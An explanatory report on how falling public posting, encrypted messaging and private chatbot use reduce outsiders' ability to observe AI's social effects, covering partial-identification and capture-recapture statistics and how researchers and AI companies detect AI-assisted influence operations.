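# Private communication channels and the observability of AI's effects on society

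## What people posted in public and where that activity has gone

The observability of an online service is how well people outside the company can detect and measure what happens on it. For most of the history of social media, it depended on posts, comments and shares that anyone, or any user of the platform, could see. Researchers used these to trace covert propaganda, look for signs of harm, and follow the spread of new products and habits. Similar questions arise about AI. Investigators want to know who uses it to manipulate others, doctors and regulators want to know who is harmed by using it, and governments want to know who has gained access to its capabilities. Much of the evidence is now in private messages and in conversations with the AI systems themselves.

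Public posts suited research because people had already written them. Survey answers depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit, whereas a post records what someone did, with a name (real or invented), a time, and often a link to the post it answered or repeated. Researchers could use those links to trace a rumour from one account to the next. Posts also cost little to collect. Twitter, now X, let outsiders query its posts through a free interface for years, and a second team could fetch the same posts to check the first team's count.

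Researchers wrote a great deal about Twitter because it was open, but most people didn't use it. *Americans' Social Media Use 2025*, a Pew Research Center survey (Gottfried and Park, 2025), found that 21% of US adults used X, formerly Twitter, compared with 71% for Facebook and 84% for YouTube.

Since then, people have begun to post less, platforms have begun to share less data about those posts (Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023), and activity has moved into messaging apps and AI chatbots. These changes call for different responses, though commentators often treat them as one. If a platform closes its API, the posts still exist, and a law or contract can require the company to share them. If people stop posting, there are no posts for a law to recover. If they move the conversation to an encrypted app, the company that runs it cannot read the messages, so forcing it to share data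 would yield little. A conversation with a chatbot, however, leaves one company with a complete written record.

### How much less people post

The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, surveys adults every year about their media habits. According to its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 49% of adult social media users post, share or comment, down from 61% in 2024. The survey covered 7,533 people aged 16 and over between late September and late November 2025. Some answered through online panels of people who had signed up to take surveys, and others in face-to-face interviews.

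Ofcom calls the trend indicative because it changed its survey method, which could easily have affected the result. In 2024, according to its technical notes, Ofcom put the social media questions only to an online panel, with 6,185 people surveyed in two waves. It adjusted that sample for time spent online because panels "tend to be low on infrequent users". The face-to-face interviews of 2025 may have reached more people who seldom go online and seldom post, so part of the 12-point fall could come from a change in who answered rather than a change in behaviour.

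Earlier figures give another reason for caution. Some kinds of activity grew between 2022 and 2024, while the method stayed the same. Ofcom's *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) shows that the share of internet users who upload videos they made themselves rose from 28% to 31% to 35%. The share who discuss and debate on social media rose from 26% to 30% in 2024, a year of British and American elections. These increases don't fit a long, steady retreat from posting. Exploration of unfamiliar websites, which has nothing to do with posting, also grew up to 2024 and then fell from 70% to 56% in the new survey. Since unrelated measures changed direction in the year the survey changed, the new survey is a plausible cause.

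Ofcom's interviews, however, point in the same direction as the headline number. Since 2005 the regulator has followed about twenty people, visiting them at home for up to 90 minutes at a time. In the latest round, some had stopped posting altogether, and others had come to prefer posts with a limited lifespan, such as Instagram Stories, to posts that stay on a profile. Twenty people are too few to estimate a percentage, but Ofcom interviewed them in the same way as before. The move to Stories also makes posting harder to study, even among people who are as active as ever, because Stories disappear after a day, before most studies begin. Posting in the UK has probably fallen, but 12 points is a shaky estimate of how far.

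The *Australian Media Uses Report* (2026), by Amanda Lotz and Gabriela Lunardi of Queensland University of Technology, draws on 70 hour-long interviews and a November 2025 online panel survey, weighted to 2,020 people aged 15 to 74. Among the 1,763 respondents who use social media, 75% send private messages at least weekly and 33% do so daily. Only 32% post to a feed at least weekly, while 42% post monthly or less and 26% never do. On YouTube, 88% had never posted a video. Reading private messages was important to 71% of users, while 29% said this of posts the platform suggested. Most interviewees saved public posts for exceptional occasions, such as a trip or a big life event.

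Lotz and Lunardi ran the survey only once, so it can't show a trend. In *How we use social media and YouTube*, Lotz (2026) guesses that people may never have much wanted to broadcast themselves, and posted in public only because early services gave them no other option. If so, public posts were once plentiful because of how those services were designed, and researchers should not expect those years to return. In both the British and the Australian figures, a post to a feed is not necessarily public. Many users show their feeds only to friends they have approved, and outside researchers never saw those posts.

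The best trend data for the United States come from the American National Election Studies, an academic survey that samples from postal addresses rather than relying on volunteers. Törnberg (2025), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared the survey's two most recent waves, with 7,449 people interviewed after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election. The average number of platforms a person used fell from 2.69 to 2.61, but the margins of error overlap. The share using no social media rose more clearly, by about 12 percentage points among people aged 65 and over and about 7 points among those under 30.

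The survey asked about posting only for Facebook and Twitter/X, and only about politics. Between 2020 and 2024, this posting fell among people at every level of partisan feeling, which Törnberg measured as the gap between a person's ratings of the two parties. People with the widest gap still posted most. Törnberg then weighted respondents by how often they said they posted, to estimate the mix of views a reader of each site would see. On Twitter/X, that mix swung by about 50 percentage points, from heavily Democratic to modestly Republican, although Democrats still slightly outnumbered Republicans among the site's users. Anyone judging users by the posts would have inferred a shift in users' politics much larger than the one that occurred, so a change in who posts can mislead observers as badly as a fall in how much people post.

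Other American data show no general decline in social media use. Gottfried and Park's Pew survey of 5,022 adults, conducted between February and June 2025, found that use of Facebook and YouTube had been roughly stable in recent years, whereas Törnberg found that both had lost reach. Since 2021, the share of adults using Instagram had risen from 40% to 50%, and the share using WhatsApp from 23% to 32%. Pew switched from telephone interviews to web and paper forms in 2023, so these comparisons need a caution similar to Ofcom's. The figures also count anyone who ever uses a service, so they don't show whether Americans are posting less about subjects other than politics.

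The cross-country evidence is mostly about news. In survey results that MyJoyOnline republished, most ways of taking part in news, such as commenting and sharing, declined over time. But the proportion of people sharing news through private messaging apps rose from 17% in 2018 to 22% in 2023, with the most growth in Latin America, Southeast Asia and Southern Europe. A newer survey by the Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In these markets, WhatsApp has grown steadily as a source of news, while Facebook Messenger has shown little growth in a decade, according to NewscastStudio's *Reuters Institute releases 2026 Digital News Report* (2026). So people are moving to particular apps rather than to messaging in general.

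None of these surveys tracks the same people over time to see whether they move from public feeds to private chats. User counts would probably miss such a move because messaging is already so common. In the UK, 95% of internet users sent messages or made calls online in 2024, and 82% used WhatsApp, which leaves little room for growth. A shift would show up in the number of messages sent, which only the messaging companies could count.

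### What messaging apps hide, and from whom

With ordinary encryption in transit, a messaging app scrambles a message between the phone and the company's servers, where the company can read it. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipients read the message.

Two phones can agree on a secret without revealing anything useful to the company that carries everything they exchange. In the classic method, published by Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman in 1976, a number *g* and a very large prime number *p* are public. Ana's phone picks a secret number *a* and publishes the remainder after dividing *g*^*a* by *p*. Ben's phone does the same with a secret number *b*. Each phone then raises the other's published number to the power of its own secret number and divides by *p*. Both get the same remainder, which is also the remainder after dividing *g*^(*ab*) by *p*, and the two apps use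 it as the key to their messages. The company sees both published numbers, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out *a* or *b* from them when *p* is large enough. Messaging apps use a more elaborate version of this method and keep changing the key during the conversation.

The protection ends at the phone. Anyone in the chat can copy a message, forward it or show it to a journalist.

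Encrypting a message's text also leaves its metadata, such as the sender, the time, the group and the number of forwards. Metadata can show that a person writes to an oncologist every week, or that one account joined two hundred groups in an afternoon. When Brazilian legislators proposed making messaging companies retain it, Data Privacy Brazil objected that such data is "as revealing as the content itself".

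Messaging apps now also contain semi-public channels, meaning large groups, communities or broadcast channels that outsiders can join or follow. Telegram allows up to 200,000 members in a group, and both Telegram and WhatsApp offer channels with no audience limit. In Lebanon, the Samir Kassir Foundation, a press freedom organisation, mapped 37 public WhatsApp news groups in 2023 and found that they reached 59,653 people directly. Outsiders can read such groups after joining them, but they can't draw a fair sample without a full list of groups. Covert political campaigns now use these groups too.

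For the same reason, in January 2026 the European Commission placed WhatsApp's Channels, but not its private messages, under the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online services.

The table compares four messaging apps with a typical chatbot. Most of its information on the apps comes from the Partnership for Information and Democracy's *Identifying Solutions to Protect Information Integrity on Private Messaging Platforms* (2026), a report for a group of 57 states. Meta owns both WhatsApp and Messenger.

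| Service | Who can read the content | Who holds the metadata | Parts that outsiders can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Sender and recipients; in Channels, Meta too | Meta | Channels; groups of up to 1,024 people with an open invitation link |
| Telegram | Participants and Telegram, except in calls and one-to-one "secret chats" | Telegram | Channels; groups of up to 200,000 people, which users can find by searching |
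| Signal | Sender and recipients | Signal holds little, since by the Partnership's account it encrypts metadata too | Groups of up to 1,000 people, if a member shares a link |
| Messenger | Sender and recipients in personal chats | Meta | Chats and channels attached to Facebook groups and pages |
| Typical chatbot | The user and the AI provider | The AI provider | None, unless a user publishes a conversation |

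Two entries need explanation. Signal has to know which account a message is for in order to deliver it, so its design reduces the metadata but doesn't eliminate it. For chatbots, the AI provider (a company that runs a model others use through an app or an interface) normally runs the model on its own computers. The model can't answer a question that is still encrypted, so encryption protects the question only on its way to the provider.

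The same holds when a messaging app contains a chatbot, as WhatsApp does in many countries. As the Partnership points out, AI models generally do not run on the user's phone, so a feature that summarises a chat or drafts a reply can send content outside the encrypted chat. A family WhatsApp group may therefore contain both messages that Meta cannot read and questions to Meta's assistant that it can read.

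### Who can see now

People have taken up chatbots quickly. Ofcom found that 54% of UK adults used AI tools in 2025, up from 31% in 2024 and 23% in 2023, though it changed its method between 2024 and 2025, so those two figures aren't strictly comparable. Among those aged 16 to 24 the figure was 79%. About 12% of AI users, or roughly one UK adult in fifteen, said they used the tools for conversation, rising to 19% of users aged 25 to 34. Some of the people Ofcom interviewed had asked a chatbot for advice on a break-up, or kept it open for company while they worked from home. In the Reuters Institute's international survey, 10% of people used chatbots for news, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Some of these exchanges would once have been questions on a public forum, but nobody outside the chatbot companies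 can say how many.

Observability, which covers only what people outside a company can detect, has fallen, but much of the ability to see what people do online has arguably passed from the public to companies. A public feed showed what a person chose to publish. A chatbot's logs can hold the question, the answer, the follow-up an hour later and the same worry the next night, in order and under one account, including much that the person would never have posted. A provider could find out far more than any reader of Twitter could about how many users lean on its product in a crisis, or which trades have begun to use it for skilled work.

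Companies can more often read what people write to chatbots than what they send in private messages. When a conversation moves from a public Facebook page to an encrypted WhatsApp group, neither Meta nor outsiders can read the text, though Meta keeps the metadata. Developers of open-weight models also can't see how people use them, because anyone can download the models and run them on their own machine. Even a company that holds records may not study them, may delete them, or may publish only the findings that suit it. Outsiders can't recount an AI provider's user conversations to correct a mistake, as academics could when another team miscounted posts on Twitter.

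## What can be inferred when part of the activity is hidden

People who can see only part of an activity can still learn something about the whole, but how much they learn depends on what they assume about the rest. Statisticians have worked on this problem for two centuries, often to account for unanswered surveys, uncaught fish and unreported killings. The same methods apply to social media posts and chatbot users.

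### How wide the range is

As an illustration, suppose that 40% of chatbot users write publicly about their experience with chatbots. Suppose also that 2% of these users truthfully report coming to harm by acting on bad advice, and that the other 98% came to no such harm. Those who report harm make up 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% of all users. Nothing is known about the 60% of users who don't write publicly, so the data show only that the overall rate is between 0.8%, if none of them were harmed, and 60.8%, if all of them were.

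If a share *p* of the activity is visible and researchers measure a rate *r* there, the true rate lies between *p* × *r* and *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*). The economist Charles Manski (2026) derives this range in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* and calls the approach partial identification, because the data narrow the answer without settling on one value. The width of the range equals the hidden share, however large the sample. For example, if 40% of the activity is visible and the rate there is 2%, the true rate lies between 0.8% and 60.8%. Another million public posts would measure the 2% more precisely, but the range would still be 60 percentage points wide. Researchers may also have to guess the visible share. If it could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, the range in the example widens to between 0.6% and 70.6%.

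Most researchers avoid such a wide range by assuming that the hidden cases resemble the visible ones, which statisticians call "missing at random". This assumption gives 2% again. Manski thinks scientists agree on it only for an ideal randomised experiment, where a lottery decides which outcomes go unseen. The people who stopped posting or moved to WhatsApp were not chosen by lottery.

The range of 0.8% to 60.8% shows that the 2% figure comes mostly from the assumption. The usual objection is that a regulator could do little with a range this wide. The statistician William Cochran, who helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, thought by 1977 that the results were too wide to be useful. Researchers can get a narrower range by choosing an assumption that is weaker than the one behind the 2% figure and easier to defend. For example, if they accept that the rate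 among silent users is between half and three times the public rate, or 1% to 6%, then the overall rate lies between 1.4% and 4.4%. Anyone who doubts the "three times" can put in another number and recalculate.

A small survey of silent users can narrow the estimate further. Suppose researchers draw 500 silent users at random, all of them answer, and 15 (3%) report a harm. Allowing for chance, the rate among silent users is probably between 1.8% and 4.9%, which puts the overall rate between 1.9% and 3.7%. Refusals undo much of this gain. If the researchers had to approach 1,000 people to get those 500 answers, anywhere from none to all of the 500 who didn't answer could have a harm to report. The rate among silent users could then be anything from 1.5% to 51.5%, and the overall rate anything from 1.7% to 31.7%, even before allowing for chance.

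It also helps to know why data are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) reports substantially narrower ranges for the HIV infection rate in Malawi when the analysis accounts for the different recorded reasons that test results were missing. Online, some activity may be hidden because a platform closed its research interface while its users carried on as before. Their posts probably resemble the ones researchers used to collect, so assuming they are missing at random is fairly safe. If such closures explain 25 of the 60 hidden percentage points in the example, assuming a 2% rate for those users alone cuts the upper limit from 60.8% to 36.3%.

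### Who stops posting

Selection bias arises when a person's chance of appearing in the data is linked to what the researchers want to measure. For example, the politics of Twitter/X posts swung between 2020 and 2024. In the same American survey data, Törnberg found that Democrats kept visiting the site but posted much less. This made them less likely to appear in a sample of posts, a change that a count of users would have missed.

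*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) studied selection in a single Reddit forum, r/Brexit. It divided 871,955 posts and comments from November 2015 to February 2021 into 27 periods and recorded who wrote in each. Of these users, 70.5% appeared in only one period, and fewer than 1% stayed active across three or more in a row. Changes in people's opinions can therefore be measured only for the users who came back.

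The 23,540 users who returned, out of 56,111 active users, were not typical. They were more likely to take a side on Brexit (54% against 42%), but their posts leaned less strongly on average. Whether people returned depended mainly on how much they wrote. Once Rizoiu and colleagues adjusted for that and for the number of people each user had exchanged replies with, the strength of a user's views made no clear difference. An automatic classifier estimated people's views, and it did much better than chance but still made many errors. The finding that most users did not return is more reliable, because it needs only a record of who posted when.

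No single rule for correcting the data, such as "moderates leave and extremists stay", fits both the American survey and r/Brexit. In the survey the strongest partisans posted most, but on r/Brexit the users who stayed were milder on average than the users as a whole. With AI the direction of the bias is even harder to guess. Someone ashamed of depending on a chatbot may never mention it in public, while a bereaved family may post about its loss because it wants others to know.

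### False trends

A biased sample can still show change correctly if the bias is the same every year, but not if the share of people who post is changing. Ofcom reported that the share of users who post fell from 61% to 49%. Suppose that AI harms 1,000 out of 100,000 users each year, and that everyone harmed who posts at all reports it. The public record would hold 610 reports in the first year and 490 in the second, a fall of a fifth with no change in harm. A government that had brought in a safety rule between the two years might well have taken credit for the drop. Harm could even have risen by 24%, to about 1,245 people, while the number of reports stayed at 610.

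Estimating cases by dividing the reports by the share of people who post again assumes that people who come to harm go quiet at the same rate as everyone else. If they do, 610 ÷ 0.61 and 490 ÷ 0.49 both correctly give 1,000 cases. But suppose they are more willing to speak, and 58% of them still post in the second year. Dividing their 580 reports by 0.49 gives about 1,184 cases, a rise of 18% that never happened. The divisor can also be wrong, and Ofcom's probably is to some degree, because Ofcom changed its survey method.

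### Why links disappear faster than posts

When some posts are hidden, the number of posts investigators can count falls in proportion to the share hidden, but the number of links they can find between posts falls faster. They look for coordinated accounts largely by finding pairs of accounts that do the same thing at nearly the same time, such as sharing the same web address, so they need to see both accounts' posts. If they see each post with probability *q*, independently of the others, they see both with probability *q*². Investigators who see half the posts therefore see about a quarter of the matching pairs, and those who see a tenth see about a hundredth.

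Hiding half of the posts can reduce an investigator's chance of flagging two accounts by far more than half. Suppose two accounts have posted eight matching pairs, and an investigator flags any two accounts with five or more matches. The investigator would flag them if every post were visible. If only a random half of the posts are visible, about two matches remain visible on average, because both posts in a pair must be visible, and the chance of seeing at least five is under 3%.

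What can be inferred depends on whether single posts or whole accounts are hidden. *Estimation of Vertex Degrees in a Sampled Network* (2017) covers the case where each member of a network stays visible with the same probability. As with single posts, the chance of seeing both members of a pair is the square of that probability. Suppose an operation runs 20 accounts, which form 190 pairs, and ten accounts move into private groups. The remaining ten form only 45 pairs, but each pair keeps its full history, so the group may still stand out.

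Whether a smaller group still stands out depends on its size, the number of ordinary accounts around it, and how closely its members act together. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculated a limit below which no method can reliably tell a coordinated group from chance. They score each pair of accounts by how unlikely its timing would be if the two acted independently, and define the signal as the average excess in that score within the group. For a small group of *k* accounts among *n*, the signal must exceed roughly the square root of 2 ln(*n*/*k*)/(*k* − 1). For example, 50 coordinated accounts among 10,000 need a signal of about 0.47. If half of all the accounts disappear from view, leaving 25 among 5,000, the remaining ones need about 0.66, so their timing must be some 40% further from chance to be detected.

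Investigators can recover part of the loss by comparing several independent kinds of action, such as links, hashtags and replies. The limit is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of kinds, so comparing four kinds halves it. But Iannucci and colleagues also tested search methods on 26 known operations and found that they returned tight clusters of accounts even when they had missed the operation. An investigator with too little data is therefore likely to get a cluster that looks convincing but contains the wrong accounts.

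Wu, Rizoiu and Xie (2020), in *Variation across Scales*, measured what happens to links in a real sample. Twitter's free stream then delivered no more than 50 tweets a second to any one program. The researchers ran one program that tracked a list of terms related to bullying, and eight more that split the same search and together caught almost everything. Over two weeks in October 2019, the single program collected 52.7% of the tweets but only 38.9% of the retweet cascades (an original tweet and its retweets). It showed 29.6% as many cascades with at least 50 retweets as the full data, and every one of them had gaps. The typical delay between one retweet and the next appeared to be 106 seconds instead of 23, which would have badly misled anyone searching for accounts that act within seconds of each other.

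The program also missed tweets unevenly. It caught 78% of tweets at one hour of the day and 41% at another. Within each second, it caught nearly all the tweets sent at certain milliseconds and as few as 6% at others, so someone running automated accounts could have timed posts to avoid researchers. Simple counts could be estimated much more accurately, because Twitter sent a running total of the tweets it had withheld. Using that total, Wu and colleagues estimated that the sample missed 26.1% of users entirely, and the true figure was 26.0%. Messaging companies give outsiders no such total for private messages.

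### Counting operations that nobody has listed

A different method, capture–recapture, estimates how many cases nobody has found. Ecologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two lists of influence operations can serve as the two catches. Suppose one company has found 40 operations, another has found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The first company found 12 of the second company's 30, or 40%. If its 40 operations are also 40% of all operations, the total is about 100. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, so 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100. The two lists together name 58 different operations, which leaves about 42 that neither company has found.

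The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an operation on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the argument over such assumptions to the 1820s, when the statistician Adolphe Quetelet gave up on the method. The lists contain no information about how the cases missing from both relate to the rest. A third list lets researchers estimate how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other, but they still need some assumption about the unseen cases that the data can't test.

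Shared tips break independence and make the estimate too low. If one company tells the other about an operation, it appears on both lists, and the overlap grows without either company having searched more thoroughly. If there are really 100 operations and the lists still hold 40 and 30, but shared tips raise the overlap from 12 to 18, the formula gives 67. AI companies do share tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* describes how the company shared detailed threat indicators with others in the industry and drew on years of published research by outside investigators. Even without sharing tips, two companies will find many of the same operations if they read the same public investigations, or if both catch the careless operations and miss the careful ones.

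Estimating the number of unrecorded killings from the overlap between two lists gives too low a figure when both lists tend to record the same killings. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used this method to estimate that police had killed 7,427 people in 2003–2009 and 2011, about 28% of them on neither list. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, pointed out that both lists probably favoured killings that had drawn public attention. They applied the degree of overlap between lists of killings in Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria to the American lists, and estimated about 10,000 deaths, 47% of them unrecorded. That figure holds only if American record-keeping resembles record-keeping in those countries. The evidence that the Bureau's estimate was too low is stronger, since 68% to 93% of the pairs of lists in each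 country overlapped more than independent lists would.

The estimate can also be too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) gives an example with two regions and two lists. One list includes 90% of the people in the first region and 10% of those in the second, and the other list does the reverse. If each region has 50 people, each list has 50 names but the two share only about nine, so the formula gives 278 people when there are 100. The same overestimate could occur with two AI companies if one specialised in Russian operations and the other in Chinese ones.

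The companies may also fail to notice that they have found the same operation, because they give operations their own names and see different parts of them. In the first example, overlooking three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 100 to 133. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted an operation it called "A2Z" and linked it to one exposed by Anthropic only the next year, after Anthropic had published its findings.

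Since nobody can measure these errors directly, it is again more honest to give a range than a single figure. *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues, 2020) applies Manski's reasoning to overlapping lists. In the example, if being on one list multiplies an operation's odds of being on the other by between one and three, the total lies between 100 and 184. If shared tips are the main problem, as seems likely among AI companies, 100 is closer to a minimum than to a best guess.

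Even the top of that range excludes operations that could not have appeared on either list. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI learned this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports also described staff using AI models on their own machines. If they had used only those models, OpenAI would have had no record of the campaign to list.

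## Detecting influence operations that use AI

An influence operation is a coordinated attempt to shape opinion that hides who is behind it. Even planners who leave no record with an AI company usually have to publish something. Outside researchers search this public material for accounts that pose as unrelated people but behave as if one person ran them. They can do this without deciding whether a given post is true.

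### From shared links to a suspect

The usual method starts with a table in which each row is an account and each column is something accounts can share, such as a web address, a hashtag, an image or a sentence. Researchers collect posts over a period such as the month before an election and mark which accounts shared which items.

Two accounts sharing the same popular news story is weak evidence that they are connected, so researchers give rare items more weight. A common formula is ln(*N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the table and *n* is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a story that 5,000 of them shared has a weight of 0.69, while a link that five shared has a weight of 7.6.

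The researchers then score how similar each pair of accounts is. They add up the squared weights of the items both accounts shared and divide the total by the product of the two accounts' lengths. An account's length is the square root of the sum of squared weights for everything it shared. The result, known as cosine similarity, is 0 for accounts with nothing in common and 1 for accounts that shared exactly the same things. Suppose account A shared the popular story and two of the obscure links. Account B shared the story, one of A's obscure links and another obscure link, so its similarity to A is 0.50. Account C shared the story and two obscure links that A didn't share, so its similarity to A is 0.004.

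Ten thousand accounts make about 50 million pairs, so researchers keep only the pairs that score above a threshold. If one innocent pair in 100,000 passes by chance, about 500 false links remain. A higher threshold removes most of them, but it also drops the quieter accounts in a real operation. To choose a threshold, researchers can shuffle the table at random, keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity the same, and see how high the scores go without coordination. This method underestimates how alike honest people can be, because people with a common interest, such as supporters of the same football club, also share obscure links.

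Software then links each remaining pair of accounts and searches for clusters, which are groups of accounts with many links among themselves and few to others. A typical result might include a fan club, a newspaper's regional accounts, some activists who agreed to post at noon, and perhaps an influence operation. All of these groups are coordinated, but only the influence operation is deceptive, so a person has to examine the accounts to identify it.

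OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns from China and includes a small example of investigators linking accounts by hand. One group of accounts on X posted criticism of American tariffs written by ChatGPT. Another group falsely claimed that a leak of their ChatGPT data had damaged their lives. Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. The investigators checked every account that had quoted the post and judged them all inauthentic. The accounts dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended them all on its own initiative. OpenAI concluded that the two groups were probably one operation. Anyone could have compared the public posts, but OpenAI knew where to start because it had seen some of the text being written.

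Identifying the sponsor is even harder. OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for, even though their prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform.

### Where the method weakens

AI makes influence operations harder to detect by searching for copied text. Operators used to paste one sentence into many accounts, so a search for that sentence would find them. A language model can word the same point differently for each account. Researchers can instead use software that scores how similar posts are in meaning, but people who sincerely agree also paraphrase one another. This method produces more false matches, so researchers have to set a higher threshold for treating accounts as coordinated.

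Rewording a text does not change its links, images or time of publication. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites that a French advertising agency ran with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. The agency varied the tone of the articles to suit readers in different regions, but on 11 September 2025 the sites published nearly the same story about Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. All the sites ran on shared infrastructure, and the agency had registered their addresses within a ten-week period.

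Many operators don't vary the text. OpenAI traced comments from a Russian operation to X and Telegram by searching for exact matches.

When accounts post less, each account's row in the table has fewer entries. Coincidence is unlikely to explain 60 items in common between two accounts that have each shared 200, but it could easily explain one item in common between two accounts that have each shared three. The number of matching pairs also falls faster than the number of posts, as the previous section explained. Because so many real users now rarely post, a nearly silent account no longer looks odd.

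Activity in private groups is missing from the data used for detection, so no choice of threshold can reveal it. Investigators can still observe the points where private and public activity meet, such as an advert or a public page that invites people into a group.

### Manipulation inside messaging apps

In 2024, researchers at New York University's Stern School of Business described three ways political operators use messaging apps to manipulate people on a large scale. The operators send one message to many people at once through broadcast features, use business accounts that the apps created for companies to message customers in volume, and hide behind false identities.

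Influence operations leave very different traces in channels, business messages and groups. A channel that anyone can follow is as readable as a public feed, although outsiders can't see where its followers forward the messages. A message from a business account arrives in a one-to-one chat, so the recipient can't compare it with the thousands of others sent that day. Members of a group can see a false identity's name and perhaps its telephone number, but they can't tell whether the same person is running similar characters in 50 other groups. Detection on public platforms depends on comparing accounts, which in private chats only the app company could do, and then only from metadata.

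The Stern study included a survey of users in nine countries. Surveys are one of the few ways to learn what arrives in private chats, and they can show how often people remember receiving political messages there, but they measure influence poorly. People can't report a covert campaign that they mistook for a neighbour's opinion. Some will deny that any message could sway them, while others will say a message gave them a view they already held. Even accurate answers cover only the messages that respondents recognised as political.

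Operators often combine messaging apps with public platforms, so investigators can start with the public activity. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a Russian network that ran Facebook Pages as well as Telegram channels that impersonated prominent Ukrainian politicians. In November 2026, DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, published an investigation of how political messaging spread through Facebook groups of the Armenian diaspora before Armenia's elections.

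### What AI companies see

A social media company usually first sees an influence operation after its posts are circulating. An AI provider may see it earlier, while the operators are choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic says it cannot observe an operation after it goes live and then relies on public research and data from other companies.

AI providers can see influence operations in detail, because operators use chatbots for office work as well as propaganda. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude write a radio station's employment contracts, which required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The same user had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. Analyzing the station's output would not have revealed the loyalty requirement or Claude's role in evaluating staff.

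AI providers can also see parts of private conversations. In two fraud schemes that OpenAI exposed in February 2026, the criminals lured victims with adverts or fake websites and then moved them to messaging apps such as Telegram. They used ChatGPT to translate or draft the messages they exchanged with victims there. An outsider could have found the adverts, but OpenAI could read much of the conversations that followed because the criminals kept pasting them into ChatGPT.

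The table shows seven influence operations from the companies' 2026 reports. The last column mixes views, followers and engagement because the companies measure different things, so it gives only a rough idea of the operations' relative size.

| Operation | Reported by | Accounts and channels | Measured reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food", linked to the Russian Rybar network | OpenAI | Accounts on X and Telegram | Six posts from one batch had between 57 and more than 150,000 views |
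| Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | OpenAI | X, YouTube, Pixiv and Blogspot | At most 4 views for a YouTube video and 108 for an image on Pixiv |
| "Tech and Tariffs", from China | OpenAI | X | Little or no engagement |
| Influence for hire, from Israel | Meta | 215 Facebook accounts, 4 Pages and 1,044 Instagram accounts; also TikTok, X and websites | About 32,500 followers on Facebook and 248,000 on Instagram |
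| "International Burke Institute", from Russia | Meta | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts; also Telegram, TikTok, YouTube and X | About 200 followers on each of Facebook and Instagram |
| Pro-Russian Pages run from France and Spain | Meta | 8 Facebook accounts, 24 Pages and 6 Instagram accounts | About 184,200 followers on Facebook and 5,400 on Instagram |
| Fake news sites of a French agency | Anthropic | About 70 websites and more than 320 X accounts | 8,913 articles, most with little engagement |

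Fish Food comes close to a controlled comparison. One prompt produced seven posts, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed post came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least viewed came from one with 827. OpenAI inferred that the number of followers mattered more than the use of AI. Six posts are too few to settle the question, but they had the same author, subject and model, so the accounts are the obvious difference between them.

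In the campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, investigators could compare what the operators claimed with what they achieved. One of the status reports that the Chinese user had ChatGPT edit named a hashtag the campaign had launched. Investigators searched for it and found cartoons of Takaichi that almost nobody had viewed. The same user's reports described a much larger programme, with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics. OpenAI could match some of this to public posts, but it had to rely on the operators for the totals, and they had an incentive to impress their superiors. It also warned that its evidence was probably incomplete, since the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

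The Burke Institute case began with a tip from OpenAI to Meta. The operators had invented an Israel-based think tank and a "sovereignty index" meant to show that countries were losing their independence to the United States, NATO and the EU. They gave the institute's fictitious analysts AI-generated portraits and videos of the same faces speaking to camera, and they placed fabricated papers on sites that host real academic research. They spent about $6,400 on adverts and ended up with about 400 followers.

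Meta reports that its investigators identified some use of generative AI in every covert network described in its August report, from profile photos to automated production of text and video. A year earlier, it had seen this as an occasional tactic of the best-resourced groups. The finding covers only the networks that Meta caught and chose to publish. It also does not show whether the AI helped them, and the Burke Institute suggests that sometimes it did not help much.

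The companies' reports are hard to check, and the companies are not neutral. OpenAI's June report is about posts that attacked OpenAI and the data centres its industry needs. The operators linked to genuine news stories and, as OpenAI acknowledges, exploited real public concern about electricity prices. A company criticised in this way could be tempted to blame foreign operations for the criticism. OpenAI played the operation down, saying it found no evidence of spread beyond the operators' own accounts, which makes exaggeration less likely. But nobody outside the company can read the prompts it based the attribution on. Meta and Anthropic publish lists of the web addresses and accounts involved, which lets other researchers verify at least the public part of a case.

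### Cheap content and the fear of swarms

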